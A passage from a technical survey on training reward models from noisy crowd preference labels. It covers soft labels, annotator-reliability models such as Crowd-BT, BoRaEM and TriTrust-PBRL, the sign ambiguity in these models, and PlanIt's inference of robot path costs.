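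Chhan and colleagues believe the gains accumulate, because better labels early on lead to better behaviour to compare later. The results fit this explanation, but the favourable crowd came from the top of the usual range, so a typical crowd would probably benefit less. The researchers ran each condition ten times and left out the two best and two worst runs, which makes the results look more stable than they were.

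Another experiment tested whether the weights can reveal a minority. Eleven simulated annotators wanted a one-legged robot to move forward fast, and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the weights separated the two groups, with a boundary near zero. After 100,000 steps, they no longer did. By then, the robot's fastest attempts were also those in which it jumped highest, so both groups preferred the same ones.

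The same thing happened with a crowd split into groups of 110 and 40. At 25,000 steps, an automatic clustering method found two groups without being given the number of groups. When the researchers combined the labels within each group, the error rate against that group's own goal was about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority. At 100,000 steps, the method found only one group.

The later policy, which Chhan and colleagues conclude satisfied everyone, learned from the average of the two true rewards, not from the crowd's labels. Training on labels that followed the majority might have produced a robot that runs and never jumps. The experiment does show that a minority is visible only in comparisons that force a choice between the groups' goals, so developers should look for minorities early and keep some varied comparisons for later checks.

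None of these experiments used human annotators. Requiring every annotator to label every comparison is also expensive, since a crowd of 15 needs 15 labels per comparison.

### Soft labels

Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time. If two of them choose A, the chance that A is better is 70%, and if all three do, it is 93%. A majority verdict stores "A" in both cases. A soft label stores the probability q instead, and the loss becomes

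−q log P(A preferred) − (1 − q) log P(B preferred)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap is P(A preferred) − q, so training stops widening the gap once the predicted probability reaches the target probability q. For q = 0.70, this happens at a gap of 0.85. If the label simply says A is preferred (q = 1), training keeps widening the gap, because the predicted probability never reaches 1.

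Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, assume that each annotator reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability. They use EM to combine the votes with the predictions of a ranking model that sees the items' features, then train the ranking model on the resulting probabilities, which serve as soft labels. In a test on red wines with known quality scores, six simulated annotators reversed between 5% and 30% of answers. The method recovered 97.9% of the correct preferences, compared with 95.9% for majority vote. When five machine classifiers with real errors labeled handwritten digits, the two methods performed almost equally (78.1% against 78.0%). Letting each classifier's error rate depend on the kind of pair raised the result to 79.7%, which supports the objection that fixed error rates are unrealistic.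 Gupta and Narayanan also tested real Mechanical Turk ratings of children's speech, but had no correct answers to check against.

A developer has to decide whether the probability in a soft label means the chance that one response is better or the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 100 people compare two responses, 60 choose A, and each person is right 60% of the time. The log-odds formula gives a 99.97% chance that A is better, but the share of people who prefer A is 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability measures how much better A is, so the share gives a reward gap of 0.41 and the 99.97% gives a gap of 8.1. If A is only slightly better, the share is the right choice.

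Entering every individual label in the training data has the same effect as using the share of votes for each option, since the loss adds the labels up. However, careless annotators pull the share towards 50%, which makes the estimated reward gap too small. Methods such as Crowd-BT and Deep Crowd-BT address this by estimating the rewards and each annotator's reliability together.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

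Huang and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on real labels for language model responses. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first runs Dawid–Skene with the answers A, B and tie, and discards the comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. It then weights each remaining comparison in the loss, giving it more weight when the reliable annotators agree more strongly.

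Four people compared two responses to a question about the Sierpinski triangle, and all preferred the same one, so that comparison gets a high weight. They split two to two on a question about keeping food warm, so that comparison gets a low weight. The difference between the weights is modest. With the default setting, the formula gives 0.88 to a unanimous comparison, 0.59 to a three-to-one vote among equally reliable annotators, and 0.50 to an even split.

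In MultiPref, the annotators' estimated reliability averaged 0.65, with most scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The few scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had labelled very little. HelpSteer2 doesn't include annotator identifiers, so the researchers treated each position in the record (first, second and so on) as if it were one annotator. They found systematic differences between the positions, but these can't show whether any individual was reliable.

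The researchers trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SimPO, each with and without RGPO. They then measured how often the trained models beat older GPT-4 models on two automated benchmarks. Of 36 scores, 32 rose with RGPO and four fell. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came from SimPO, the method most sensitive to noisy labels. In one case on HelpSteer2, training with SimPO alone cut the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the win rate was 26.1%, still lower than before training on these labels.

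The gains with DPO were smaller. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, with AlpacaEval 2 scores corrected for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Annotators' own confidence used to filter labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without the Dawid–Skene step | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without the agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
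| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the Dawid–Skene step, but it is unclear whether better verdicts were the reason. That step raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 comparisons, while ordinary DPO trained on about 9,200. Dropping close comparisons could explain much of the gain. It would also explain why training took 19% less time, which Huang and colleagues credit to better supervision. The filter based on annotators' confidence was meant to rule out this explanation, but it removed only 4% of the labels. A fairer test would use a simple rule to discard as many comparisons as the Dawid–Skene step did, such as dropping those with the narrowest votes.

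The Arena-Hard score also varied with the setting that controls the weights, ranging from 44.3% to 46.6% across six values with no clear trend. This spread is almost as large as the full gain over DPO.

### Relabel or collect new comparisons

Repeated labels cost money that could buy new comparisons. One way to weigh the two is to measure information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle which of two equally likely options is better. A label from an annotator who is right 70% of the time carries 0.119 bits. Three such labels on one comparison carry 0.305 bits, or 0.102 per label. If the developer stores only the majority verdict, this falls to 0.082 per label. For the same number of labels, new comparisons therefore give the most information, and repeated labels reduced to a majority vote give the least.

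This calculation assumes that the options being compared cost nothing to produce. If producing a new pair costs more than about a quarter as much as a label, three labels per pair are better value, provided the developer keeps the individual votes. Game clips are cheap because training produces them anyway, but a pair of long research reports may not be. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how accurate the annotators are, and finding out may require relabelling a sample of comparisons. Several labels per item are usually worth the cost in a test set, because a wrong label there distorts the evaluation of every model.

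The developer can also collect a third label only when the first two disagree, since a third can't change the majority when they agree. If annotators are 70% accurate, the first two disagree on 42% of comparisons. This method therefore takes an average of 2.42 labels per comparison and gives the same result as collecting three every time.

When money is spent on new comparisons, the best way to choose them depends on the size of the budget. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), a method called Borda–Copeland gave more stable rewards than random pairs when labels were virtually unlimited, while another, Swiss InfoGain, worked better on a tight budget. Such gains may not hold with real crowd labels. The selection method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* matched or beat the alternatives on most of 12 tasks with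 error-free simulated labels, but did no better than random selection on crowd labels.

### Sending some comparisons to AI annotators

Language models can label comparisons far more cheaply than people can, so a developer may want to use people only where their labels help most. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a process that repeatedly adds trusted human labels to guide and supplement labels from language models. It contrasts this with an earlier approach that used no human annotators and kept only the pairs with the most confident automatic labels.

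Routing comparisons by an AI annotator's confidence could save human labels. Suppose, as an invented example, that the annotator is confident about 80% of comparisons and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the rest. Alone, it is right 88% of the time. If the developer sends the 20% it is unsure about to three people who are each right 70% of the time and uses the majority label, overall accuracy rises to about 92%. For 10,000 comparisons, this takes 6,000 human labels, compared with 30,000 if three people labeled every comparison. The benefit will be smaller if the comparisons that are hard for the AI annotator are also hard for people, which is likely when the two options are close.

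Routing by confidence never sends the AI annotator's confident mistakes to a person. Adding more AI annotators may not expose these mistakes either, since models trained on similar data are likely to share them, and a weighted vote would count their agreement as independent evidence. The developer can have people check a random sample of the confident labels, but a single crowd label per comparison is too unreliable for this check. If a crowd annotator is right 70% of the time, an AI annotator is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI annotator is right in 89% of their disagreements. The developer therefore needs to use experts or collect several human labels for each sampled comparison.

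## Learning the reward and each annotator's reliability together

Dawid and Skene's method estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with other annotators, so it needs several labels for the same comparison. A developer who has spent the whole budget on new comparisons, with one label for each, can instead estimate reliability by checking each annotator's labels against the reward model's predictions.

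Suppose Ines and Marek each label 40 pairs of clips of a walking robot that nobody else labels, and one robot is clearly faster in each pair. A reward model trained on the whole crowd's labels has learned that faster walking is better. Ines agrees with the model on 36 of her 40 pairs, while Marek agrees on 21 of his, about as often as someone clicking at random would. Other people's labels on similar clips are therefore evidence about how reliable Marek is.

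Marek's labels also helped to train the reward model, so his errors have distorted the model used to judge him. The methods in this section therefore estimate rewards and reliability together. They fit the rewards, use them to estimate each annotator's reliability, refit the rewards using those estimates, and repeat until the estimates converge.

This works only if the reward model generalises from one comparison to another. A network flexible enough to reproduce every training label would match all 40 of Marek's labels and make him appear as reliable as Ines. The risk is greatest with language models, where most responses appear in only one comparison. Scoring annotators on labels left out of the fitting is a sensible precaution.

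### Two models of an unreliable annotator

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a model called Crowd-BT. It assumes that an annotator reports the true preference with probability q and the opposite with probability 1 − q. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins, then

P(she chooses A) = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

For an annotator with q = 0.8 and a comparison with p = 0.7, the probability that she chooses A is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If she chooses A, her label matches the true preference with probability 0.56/0.62 = 0.90. If she chooses B, the probability is only 0.24/0.38 = 0.63, because the other labels favor A. Averaging these probabilities over all her labels gives a new estimate of q, as in the maximization step of EM.

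The "true preference" here is the answer an error-free annotator would have given on that occasion, which is itself partly random in a close comparison. Crowd-BT is another form of the careful-or-random model. Someone who reverses 20% of her answers produces the same probabilities as someone who answers carefully 60% of the time and clicks at random otherwise. For example, if an error-free annotator would choose a response 70% of the time, the first person would choose it 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and so would the second (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5).

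The main alternative, the trust-scaled Bradley–Terry model, multiplies the reward gap by the annotator's trust value, a. This is the ability β from the earlier account of close pairs, now estimated for each annotator:

P(she chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(r(A) − r(B))))

A trust value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Crowd-BT and the trust-scaled model differ most when one option is much better than the other. In the table, a trust value of 0.58 makes the two models match at a gap of 0.85.

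| Reward gap in A's favour | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, q = 0.8 | Trust-scaled, a = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 91% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 99% |

Under Crowd-BT, the annotator gets a fifth of even the most obvious comparisons wrong, so the model suits people who sometimes don't look, press the wrong key or misread the question. The trust-scaled model suits careful people who cannot see fine differences, because under it she makes hardly any mistakes once the difference is large enough.

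Choosing the wrong model affects the rewards as well as the reliability estimates. Suppose the gap is 4 and the annotator chooses B. Under Crowd-BT, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of only 0.05, because the label is probably one of her usual slips according to that model. Under the trust-scaled model the magnitude is 0.53, so the label pulls the two scores together about ten times as strongly. A distracted annotator can therefore considerably distort a trust-scaled fit, unless her trust value falls so far that her good labels lose most of their influence too.

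Both models can also describe an annotator who is wrong more often than right, with q below 0.5 or a below zero. Her vote for A then raises the score of B. In Bai and colleagues' harmlessness task, for example, annotators were told to pick the more harmful response, so anyone who missed that instruction would have given reversed labels throughout.

### Fitting Crowd-BT

Chen and colleagues first fit a score for each item, assuming that every annotator is perfectly reliable (q = 1). They then alternate between estimating each q with the scores fixed and refitting the scores with the q values fixed. They also add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, because otherwise the score of an item that never lost could grow without limit.

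The starting point matters because the likelihood can have several peaks, and the procedure climbs the nearest one. A convex objective would rule out misleading peaks, but Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, knew of no method for inferring answers and abilities together that had one.

Chen and colleagues tested how well the method works without repeated labels by simulating 100 annotators who gave 4,000 labels on pairs drawn from 100 items. They spread the labels over different numbers of comparisons and measured the share of item pairs that the final scores ordered correctly.

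| Comparisons | Labels on each | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Correlation between estimated and true q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 84.9% | 94.6% | 0.95 |
| 400 | 10 | 80.4% | 89.4% | 0.95 |
| 200 | 20 | 74.8% | 80.3% | 0.97 |

Crowd-BT ranked the items much better with one label per comparison than with twenty, and it estimated the annotators' accuracy almost as well. This is the clearest demonstration that repeated labels are not essential, though the conditions were favorable. When every label went to a new comparison, each item appeared in 80 comparisons on average, so its score was easy to estimate. Each simulated annotator also erred at a fixed rate regardless of how easy the comparison was, as Crowd-BT assumes.

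Chen and colleagues then asked 624 real crowd annotators which of two passages was harder to read, using 491 documents with known reading levels. The annotators gave 12,728 labels, at most 40 each. At the best setting for each method, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 67.0% when the labels were first combined by majority vote. A model that let the amount of random variation differ between annotators, much like positive trust values, reached 68.6%. Crowd-BT's gain over the ordinary model was small, but there was little to correct, since about half of the annotators were estimated to be perfectly reliable.

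Reliability estimates can also help decide whom to ask next. Chen and colleagues extended Crowd-BT to choose the comparison and the annotator together, based on how much information the answer was expected to give about both. In simulations, a version that left out the expected information about annotators improved quickly and then got worse, because it had sent many comparisons to bad annotators. On the reading task, the full method reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels, but that is only 63% accuracy, compared with 70% at best and 50% from guessing.

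### Deep Crowd-BT

Crowd-BT stores one score per item, so it cannot score a clip that nobody has compared. But training a policy requires a reward for every clip. Zhang and Kashima therefore replaced the list of scores with Deep Crowd-BT, a neural network that computes rewards from the game screen and the action taken.

They also replaced the fixed accuracy q with a separate reliability for each label, which a smaller network estimates. Its first input is the annotator's identifier, which the network converts into a short list of learned numbers describing that person. The second is the set of labels that other people gave the same comparison, grouped by answer, along with who gave them, since an answer that contradicts a trusted annotator's should count for less. The third is the reward model's prediction of the winner, since "equal" is doubtful when one clip looks far better.

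Training begins by treating all labels as correct. The reward network learns from them using the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, while the reliability network learns to output values near 0.99. Training then alternates between updating the reward network for some steps with the reliability network fixed and doing the reverse. The loss uses the Crowd-BT formula with each label's own reliability in place of q, and a tie counts as half a vote for each clip. A penalty keeps the scores near zero, because the reward network otherwise tended to produce very large values.

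Zhang and Kashima tested the method on recordings of an earlier agent playing four Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest, Enduro and BeamRider). For each game they drew 50,000 clips and had 2,500 simulated annotators compare them. Each annotator was right with a fixed probability, 70% on average, and labelled at most 20 pairs. Up to ten annotators labelled each pair. The researchers then trained a policy on the recordings with the learned rewards and judged the reward model by how well the policy performed.

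In all four games, policies improved faster with Deep Crowd-BT than with ordinary Bradley–Terry training or majority vote. They also finished with higher scores in Seaquest and Enduro. Final scores with majority vote were only slightly lower in Breakout and BeamRider, as were those with ordinary Bradley–Terry training in BeamRider.

In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, and the results were contradictory. In Breakout, removing the other annotators' labels made the policy worse. Removing the reward prediction as well, which leaves only the annotator identifier and so amounts to Crowd-BT, made the policy slightly better than the full method's. In Seaquest, the other annotators' labels made hardly any difference, but the policy got much worse without the reward prediction. Zhang and Kashima suggest that the simpler model may overfit less in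 Breakout. The experiment covered only two games with three runs of each, so the differences could also be due to chance, and it doesn't establish that the extra inputs help.

The simulation also limited how much those inputs could help. Each annotator's error rate was the same on close pairs as on obvious ones, so knowing how close a pair was could not help predict errors. The inputs could only make up for the small number of labels per person. Even a developer who knew all the right answers would measure an accuracy of 70% from 20 labels with a standard error of ten percentage points. Real annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, so the reward prediction might be more useful with them.

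Flexible reliability estimates can let a mistaken reward model go uncorrected. When a label contradicts the model, training can reduce the loss either by correcting the scores or by lowering the label's estimated reliability. If it lowers the reliability of a correct label, that label does less to correct the model. Crowd-BT is less prone to this because it estimates one reliability per annotator, so it can't discount one of a person's labels without discounting them all.

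### A faster algorithm and its guarantees

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the trust-scaled model, with trust values meant to lie between −1 and 1. Fitting it directly is awkward because the likelihood depends on the product of two unknowns, the trust value and the reward gap. Their EM algorithm, BoRaEM, adds a latent Pólya–Gamma variable for each label, which turns the logistic curve into a quadratic expression whose maximum can be found exactly. These variables don't represent anything about the annotators.

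Let d be the current reward gap in favour of the option that the annotator chose, so d is negative when she chose the lower-scoring one. In the expectation step, the algorithm computes a weight for each label:

w = tanh(ad/2) / (2ad), or 1/4 if ad = 0

The weight is largest when the model regards the answer as a toss-up. In the maximization step, the annotator's new trust value is

a = (sum of d over her labels) / (2 × sum of wd² over her labels)

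Suppose an annotator gave four labels with gaps of 2, 1, −1 and −1, and her trust value starts at 1. The weights are 0.19 for the first label and 0.23 for the others. The gaps sum to 1 and the weighted squares to 1.45. Dividing the first sum by twice the second gives her new trust value, 0.34. If the rewards stayed fixed, further rounds would bring it to about 0.29. She agreed with the reward model on only half the pairs, but her trust value is positive because she agreed with it on the pair with the largest gap. With the trust values fixed, the algorithm finds all the rewards by solving a set of linear equations. It repeats the trust and reward calculations before the next expectation step.

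Shejole and colleagues prove that the algorithm has EM's usual guarantee of approaching a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement. They prove a stronger result for the maximization step. Multiplying every trust value by every reward gives a table with one row per annotator and one column per item, and each label gives information about the difference between two entries in a row. Using results on recovering such tables from partial measurements, they show that any solution the maximization step can converge to is close to the best one for that step, up to an error that depends on how well such a table can fit the measurements.

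The conditions for this second result are far from those of real crowd data. The theorem assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfect annotator would pick the better item at most 55% of the time. It also requires more labels than there are combinations of annotator and item, whereas one of the paper's real datasets has 250,249 labels for about 37 million combinations. The proof assumes that no annotator's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, which is hard to reconcile with so many labels per person. The theorem explains why the approach is reasonable, but a developer can't use it to certify a result.

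The experiments on real crowd labels are more informative. They use two datasets. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older. The other is a version of the reading data that Chen and colleagues collected. HBTL is an earlier method that fits the trust-scaled model by gradient descent.

| Method | Pairs of faces in the right order | Pairs of passages in the right order | Running time on faces |
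|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 seconds |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 seconds |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 seconds |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 seconds |

On the face dataset, modelling the annotators gained at most 0.2 percentage points. The dataset's creators had already removed people who failed test questions about faces of very different ages, so few unreliable annotators probably remained. On the passages, the gain was 1.5 to 2 points, and Crowd-BT did best. BoRaEM and HBTL gave almost the same rankings because they fit the same model, so the new algorithm's practical advantage is speed.

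Reliability estimates mattered much more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad annotators to the face data. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some reversed the right answer. As their share rose to 44% of the crowd, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model became much worse. The trust-scaled methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. Developers could therefore gain a great deal from these models if they take labels from anybody, but may gain little if they have screened annotators well.

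The same comparison included FactorBT, a 2019 model that assumes an annotator follows the rewards in some comparisons and irrelevant features, such as position on the screen, in the rest. The developer has to list those features in advance. FactorBT scored about as well as the others on both datasets (79.16% and 69.47%), but this kind of model could be useful where annotators favour long answers or the answer on the right.

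### TriTrust-PBRL

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) brought signed trust values into reinforcement learning. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, trains one neural reward model for the whole crowd and learns one trust value per annotator, while the policy keeps producing new clips. The method uses only the annotator identifier and the label, and no two annotators need to see the same pair.

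An annotator's trust value changes according to how well her choices match the current rewards. When it is zero, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to her choosing either clip. If the clips' rewards then differ by 2, choosing the higher-reward clip raises her trust value by an amount proportional to 0.5 × 2 = 1, and choosing the other lowers it by the same amount. If the rewards differ by only 0.2, the change is a tenth as large. Random clicking raises and lowers the value equally often, so it stays near zero. The trust value of an annotator who is reliably wrong becomes negative, and the reward model then learns from the reverse of her labels.

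Hosseini and colleagues found that this simple scheme needed three changes. They rescale the trust values so that the largest absolute value is always 1, which stops them from growing without limit. They further reduce the weight of labels from low-trust annotators. They also start the reward model with a score of zero for every clip, so that all annotators' labels count equally in the first update.

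TriTrust-PBRL was tested on simulated robots with simulated annotators. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one annotator in four gave reversed preferences. The policy trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels one at a time, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and ordinary training hardly ever succeeded. When the fourth annotator clicked at random instead, every method learned the task and the differences between them shrank.

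A consistently opposed annotator was often more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, a crowd of two reliable, two random and one opposed annotator led to a score of 533. When a third random annotator replaced the opposed one, the score was 263. The advantage appeared in three of the four crowds where this replacement could be tested, and it had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each score averages only five runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the advantage itself makes sense because reversed labels contain as much information as correct ones if the developer knows they are reversed.

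In the same walking task, Hosseini and colleagues compared trust values with the fixed-error-rate formula that Crowd-BT uses, on the same reward network. Training with trust values scored about 950, and training with fixed error rates scored about 850. The difference more likely comes from the training adjustments that accompanied the trust values than from a better description of annotators, because every simulated annotator was fully reliable, fully random or fully opposed, and both formulas can describe all three types exactly (with q at 1, 0.5 or 0).

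Annotators who reverse their answers only some of the time are less useful. In a simpler simulation without a policy, annotators who reversed their answers at random a quarter or half of the time ended up with trust values near zero or slightly positive, so the method mostly ignored them.

### The sign ambiguity

A model that can invert labels has to decide whose labels to invert, and the labels alone can't settle this. Suppose a developer has fitted the trust-scaled model. Now replace every reward r with −r and every trust value a with −a. The quantity inside the logistic function becomes

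(−a)(−r(A) − (−r(B))) = (−a)(−(r(A) − r(B))) = a(r(A) − r(B))

Every label therefore has the same probability as before, so the likelihood is unchanged. In Crowd-BT, reversing the rewards changes p to 1 − p, and reversing the annotators changes q to 1 − q. The formula becomes (1 − q)(1 − p) + qp, which equals the original, so the two versions cannot be distinguished however much data is collected.

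In one version, for example, three of four annotators correctly prefer a robot that stays upright, and the fourth is always wrong. In the other, the goal is to fall over, so the fourth annotator is always right and the other three are always wrong. A policy trained on the second version learns to fall over.

Trust values have a second, milder ambiguity, because doubling all the rewards and halving all the trust values also leaves the likelihood unchanged. This rescaling doesn't affect which option scores higher, and developers remove the ambiguity by fixing the size of the rewards or of the largest trust value.

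The simplest way to fix the sign is to forbid negative trust values, but this removes the ability to invert labels. The methods above keep that ability and assume instead that good annotators outnumber bad ones. They build in this assumption by treating all annotators as equally reliable at first. The majority then determines the direction of the rewards, and later rounds reinforce it.

Hosseini and colleagues checked this in 200 simulated runs for each crowd. Their method found the right direction every time with three reliable annotators and one opposed, but never with one reliable and three opposed. When they started from large random rewards instead of zero, it was right in 36% of runs with the mostly reliable crowd, because the random starting direction determined which annotators it treated as reliable. They then tried every possible mix of ten reliable, random and opposed annotators.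 The method was right in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered opposed ones, and the number of random annotators made little difference. Reliable annotators can therefore be a minority of the crowd, as long as they outnumber those who are consistently wrong.

The ambiguity appears in simulations by Chen and colleagues, who used crowds with an average accuracy of 33% or 17%. When Crowd-BT started from the assumption that every annotator was perfect, it ordered 10.9% of pairs correctly with the first crowd and 12.2% with the second. Both rankings were mostly reversed, and flipping them would give 89.1% and 87.8%. When Crowd-BT instead started from each annotator's accuracy on five pairs with known answers, it scored 89.7% and 87.8%. Shejole and colleagues write that Crowd-BT requires such known answers, but Chen and colleagues recommend them only for crowds in which bad annotators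 may be the majority.

Resolving the sign takes little outside evidence because there are only two versions to choose between. A developer can fit the model once and ask an expert to label five comparisons on which it predicts a clear winner. If the expert is right 90% of the time, independently on each comparison, the majority of the five labels identifies the correct version 99% of the time. If the developer is training a policy at the same time, this check has to come early, because a policy trained on a reversed reward will produce clips of bad behaviour, and later comparisons may no longer include any good behaviour.

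Even with the overall direction right, the model can still learn mistakes that most annotators share, such as choosing answers with dead links. If trust values can be negative, it may even invert the labels of the one person who opens the links. It can also invert the labels of people who sincerely judge by a different criterion, for whom a single scale of reliability is the wrong model.

### Reliability that varies by subject

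Even when all annotators use the same criterion, one reliability number per annotator may not be enough. Suppose Ines is right 90% of the time about medical answers and 60% about legal ones, and the reverse is true of Marek. If they each label as many medical answers as legal ones, both are right 75% of the time overall. When they disagree about a medical answer, a model with one reliability per person gives each a 50% chance of being right. A model with a separate reliability for each subject gives Ines odds of 6 to 1 (her odds of 9 divided by Marek's 1.5), or an 86% chance of being right.

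Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that the problem can arise within a single task, because a teacher may understand some parts of it better than others. They studied this with simulated teachers in reinforcement learning. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the methods they tested each teacher's areas of expertise in advance and left estimating expertise from the labels as a separate problem.

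Czempin and colleagues took up that problem in 2025 with a method that, according to Hosseini and colleagues, trains a neural reward model together with a trust value that depends on both the annotator and the situation. Trust values can't be negative. The system learns from a fixed set of labels, and its choices don't affect later situations. Czempin and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

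Those precautions matter because letting trust vary by subject adds ambiguities. If the rewards for medical and legal answers are unrelated, and trust values can differ freely between the two subjects, the sign ambiguity applies to each subject separately. A crowd could be right about medicine and wrong about law, so having a reliable majority overall would not resolve it. Forbidding negative trust values removes the sign ambiguity but not the ambiguity of scale. Halving everyone's trust in legal matters and doubling the reward gaps between legal answers gives the same likelihood, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether the crowd knows little law or the legal answers are similar in quality.

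Reliability in each subject is also hard to estimate because annotators give few labels per subject. Someone who gives 40 labels spread evenly across ten subjects gives only four in each. Even when the correct answers are known, an accuracy of 75% estimated from four labels has a standard error of 22 percentage points, too large to distinguish a specialist from someone guessing. Models can estimate reliability more precisely by using a few broad subjects, or by assuming that a person's reliability in each subject is close to their average unless the labels give strong evidence otherwise. If nearly everyone in the crowd is weak in a subject, detecting this requires labels from someone who knows the subject.

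## Inferring the unstated reason behind a label

Reliability estimates can't help with a label like Marek's in the passport example, which is correct but may lead the reward model to credit the dead link instead of the list of documents. The developer needs the reason for the label, and can either infer it from many people's labels or ask the annotator.

### PlanIt's labels

In *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) tried to infer the unstated reasons behind crowd labels of a robot's movements. They built a website where non-experts watched videos, mostly under 15 seconds long, of a simulated robot crossing a living room or bedroom while people watched television, worked or talked. Annotators marked segments of each video as bad, neutral or good. For example, an annotator might mark a segment as bad if the robot cuts in front of someone browsing a bookshelf, and as good if it steers around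 someone walking to the door.

Annotators rated each segment on its own rather than choosing between two options, so the Bradley–Terry model is not used here. The labels are still weak. For example, if the robot drives between a viewer and the television and also passes close to an occupied desk, a label of "bad" does not show which person it disturbed. Jain and colleagues chose not to ask annotators for their reasons, to keep the task quick.

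The reason matters because the robot will have to work in other rooms. If the annotator was thinking of the television, the robot should avoid moving between viewers and screens. If she was thinking of the desk, it should keep its distance from people at work.

### One cost function per activity

Jain and colleagues treat a path as a series of waypoints, which are points on the floor, and give each waypoint a cost. A high cost means that people are likely to object to the robot being there. Six activities each have their own cost function:

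- When someone is sitting, working or reaching for something, the cost depends on the robot's direction and distance from that person.
- When someone is watching something, interacting with another person or walking towards an object, the cost depends on the robot's direction from each end of the activity and its position along the line between the two ends.

Each of these dependencies is a standard probability distribution with two parameters: von Mises for directions, normal for distances and beta for positions along the line. Each activity in the first group therefore has four parameters and each in the second has six, for a total of 30 across all activities.

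A latent variable for each waypoint represents the activity that the robot affected there. Let η(a) be the prior probability that a bad label in this room is about activity a, and let Ψ(a, t) be the value of that activity's cost function at waypoint t. The model gives a bad waypoint at t the density

Σ η(a) Ψ(a, t), summed over the activities in the room

To fit the parameters, the researchers sample several waypoints from every segment that annotators marked as "bad", multiply these sums together, and look for the parameters that maximize the product. Multiplying the same sums along a new path gives that path's cost, so the robot avoids positions like those where "bad" labels were concentrated.

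### Attributing a complaint

The fitting uses EM. In the expectation step, the program divides each bad waypoint among the activities in the room:

P(a given t) = η(a) Ψ(a, t) / (sum of η(b) Ψ(b, t) over all activities b in the room)

Suppose one person is watching television and another is working. Watching has a prior of 0.6 and a density of 0.5 at the waypoint, while working has a prior of 0.4 and a density of 0.1. The products are 0.30 and 0.04, so the program attributes the label to watching with probability 0.30/0.34 = 0.88 and to working with probability 0.12.

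The maximization step refits each activity's curves to the bad waypoints, weighted by these probabilities. To find the main direction in which a robot disturbs a viewer, the program draws an arrow from the viewer toward each waypoint, with a length equal to that waypoint's probability, and takes the direction of their sum. Suppose three bad waypoints lie at 0, 20 and 90 degrees from the line to the television, with probabilities of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.10 of being about watching. The new direction is 13 degrees. Without the weights it would be 35 degrees, because the third waypoint, which was probably about the desk, would count as much as the others.

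Rooms with a single activity make it easier to separate the reasons behind labels. When someone is only watching television, the expectation step has one possible reason to assign, so the labels directly show where a robot disturbs a viewer. That helps to divide the labels in rooms where someone is also working. If every television in the data stood in the same position relative to an occupied desk, no amount of labelling would separate disturbing the viewer from disturbing the worker.

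The fitted costs look sensible. When someone is watching television, the cost is highest close in front of them and falls quickly towards the television. When two people are talking, it is symmetrical and confined to a narrow band between them. People at work don't want the robot to pass behind them.

### How well the costs predicted new labels

The dataset contains 2,500 robot paths in 122 rooms, which Jain and colleagues rebuilt as 3D models from online pictures. They scored each path by its worst segment (1 for bad, 3 for neutral, 5 for good), reasoning that one bad segment spoils a path. For pairs of paths with different scores, they counted how often each method gave the better path the higher cost. All test rooms were new to the model. In one test, the model had trained on other rooms of the same kind. In the other, it had trained on bedrooms and was tested on living rooms, or the reverse.

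| Method | Basis of the cost | Errors, bedrooms | Errors, living rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Random numbers | 52% | 48% |
| Maximum clearance | Distance from the nearest object | 46% | 42% |
| Proximity cost | Rises steeply within a metre of objects | 44% | 42% |
| Interference count | Hand-written rules about disturbing activities | 30% | 23% |
| Interference count × proximity cost | Both of these | 32% | 29% |
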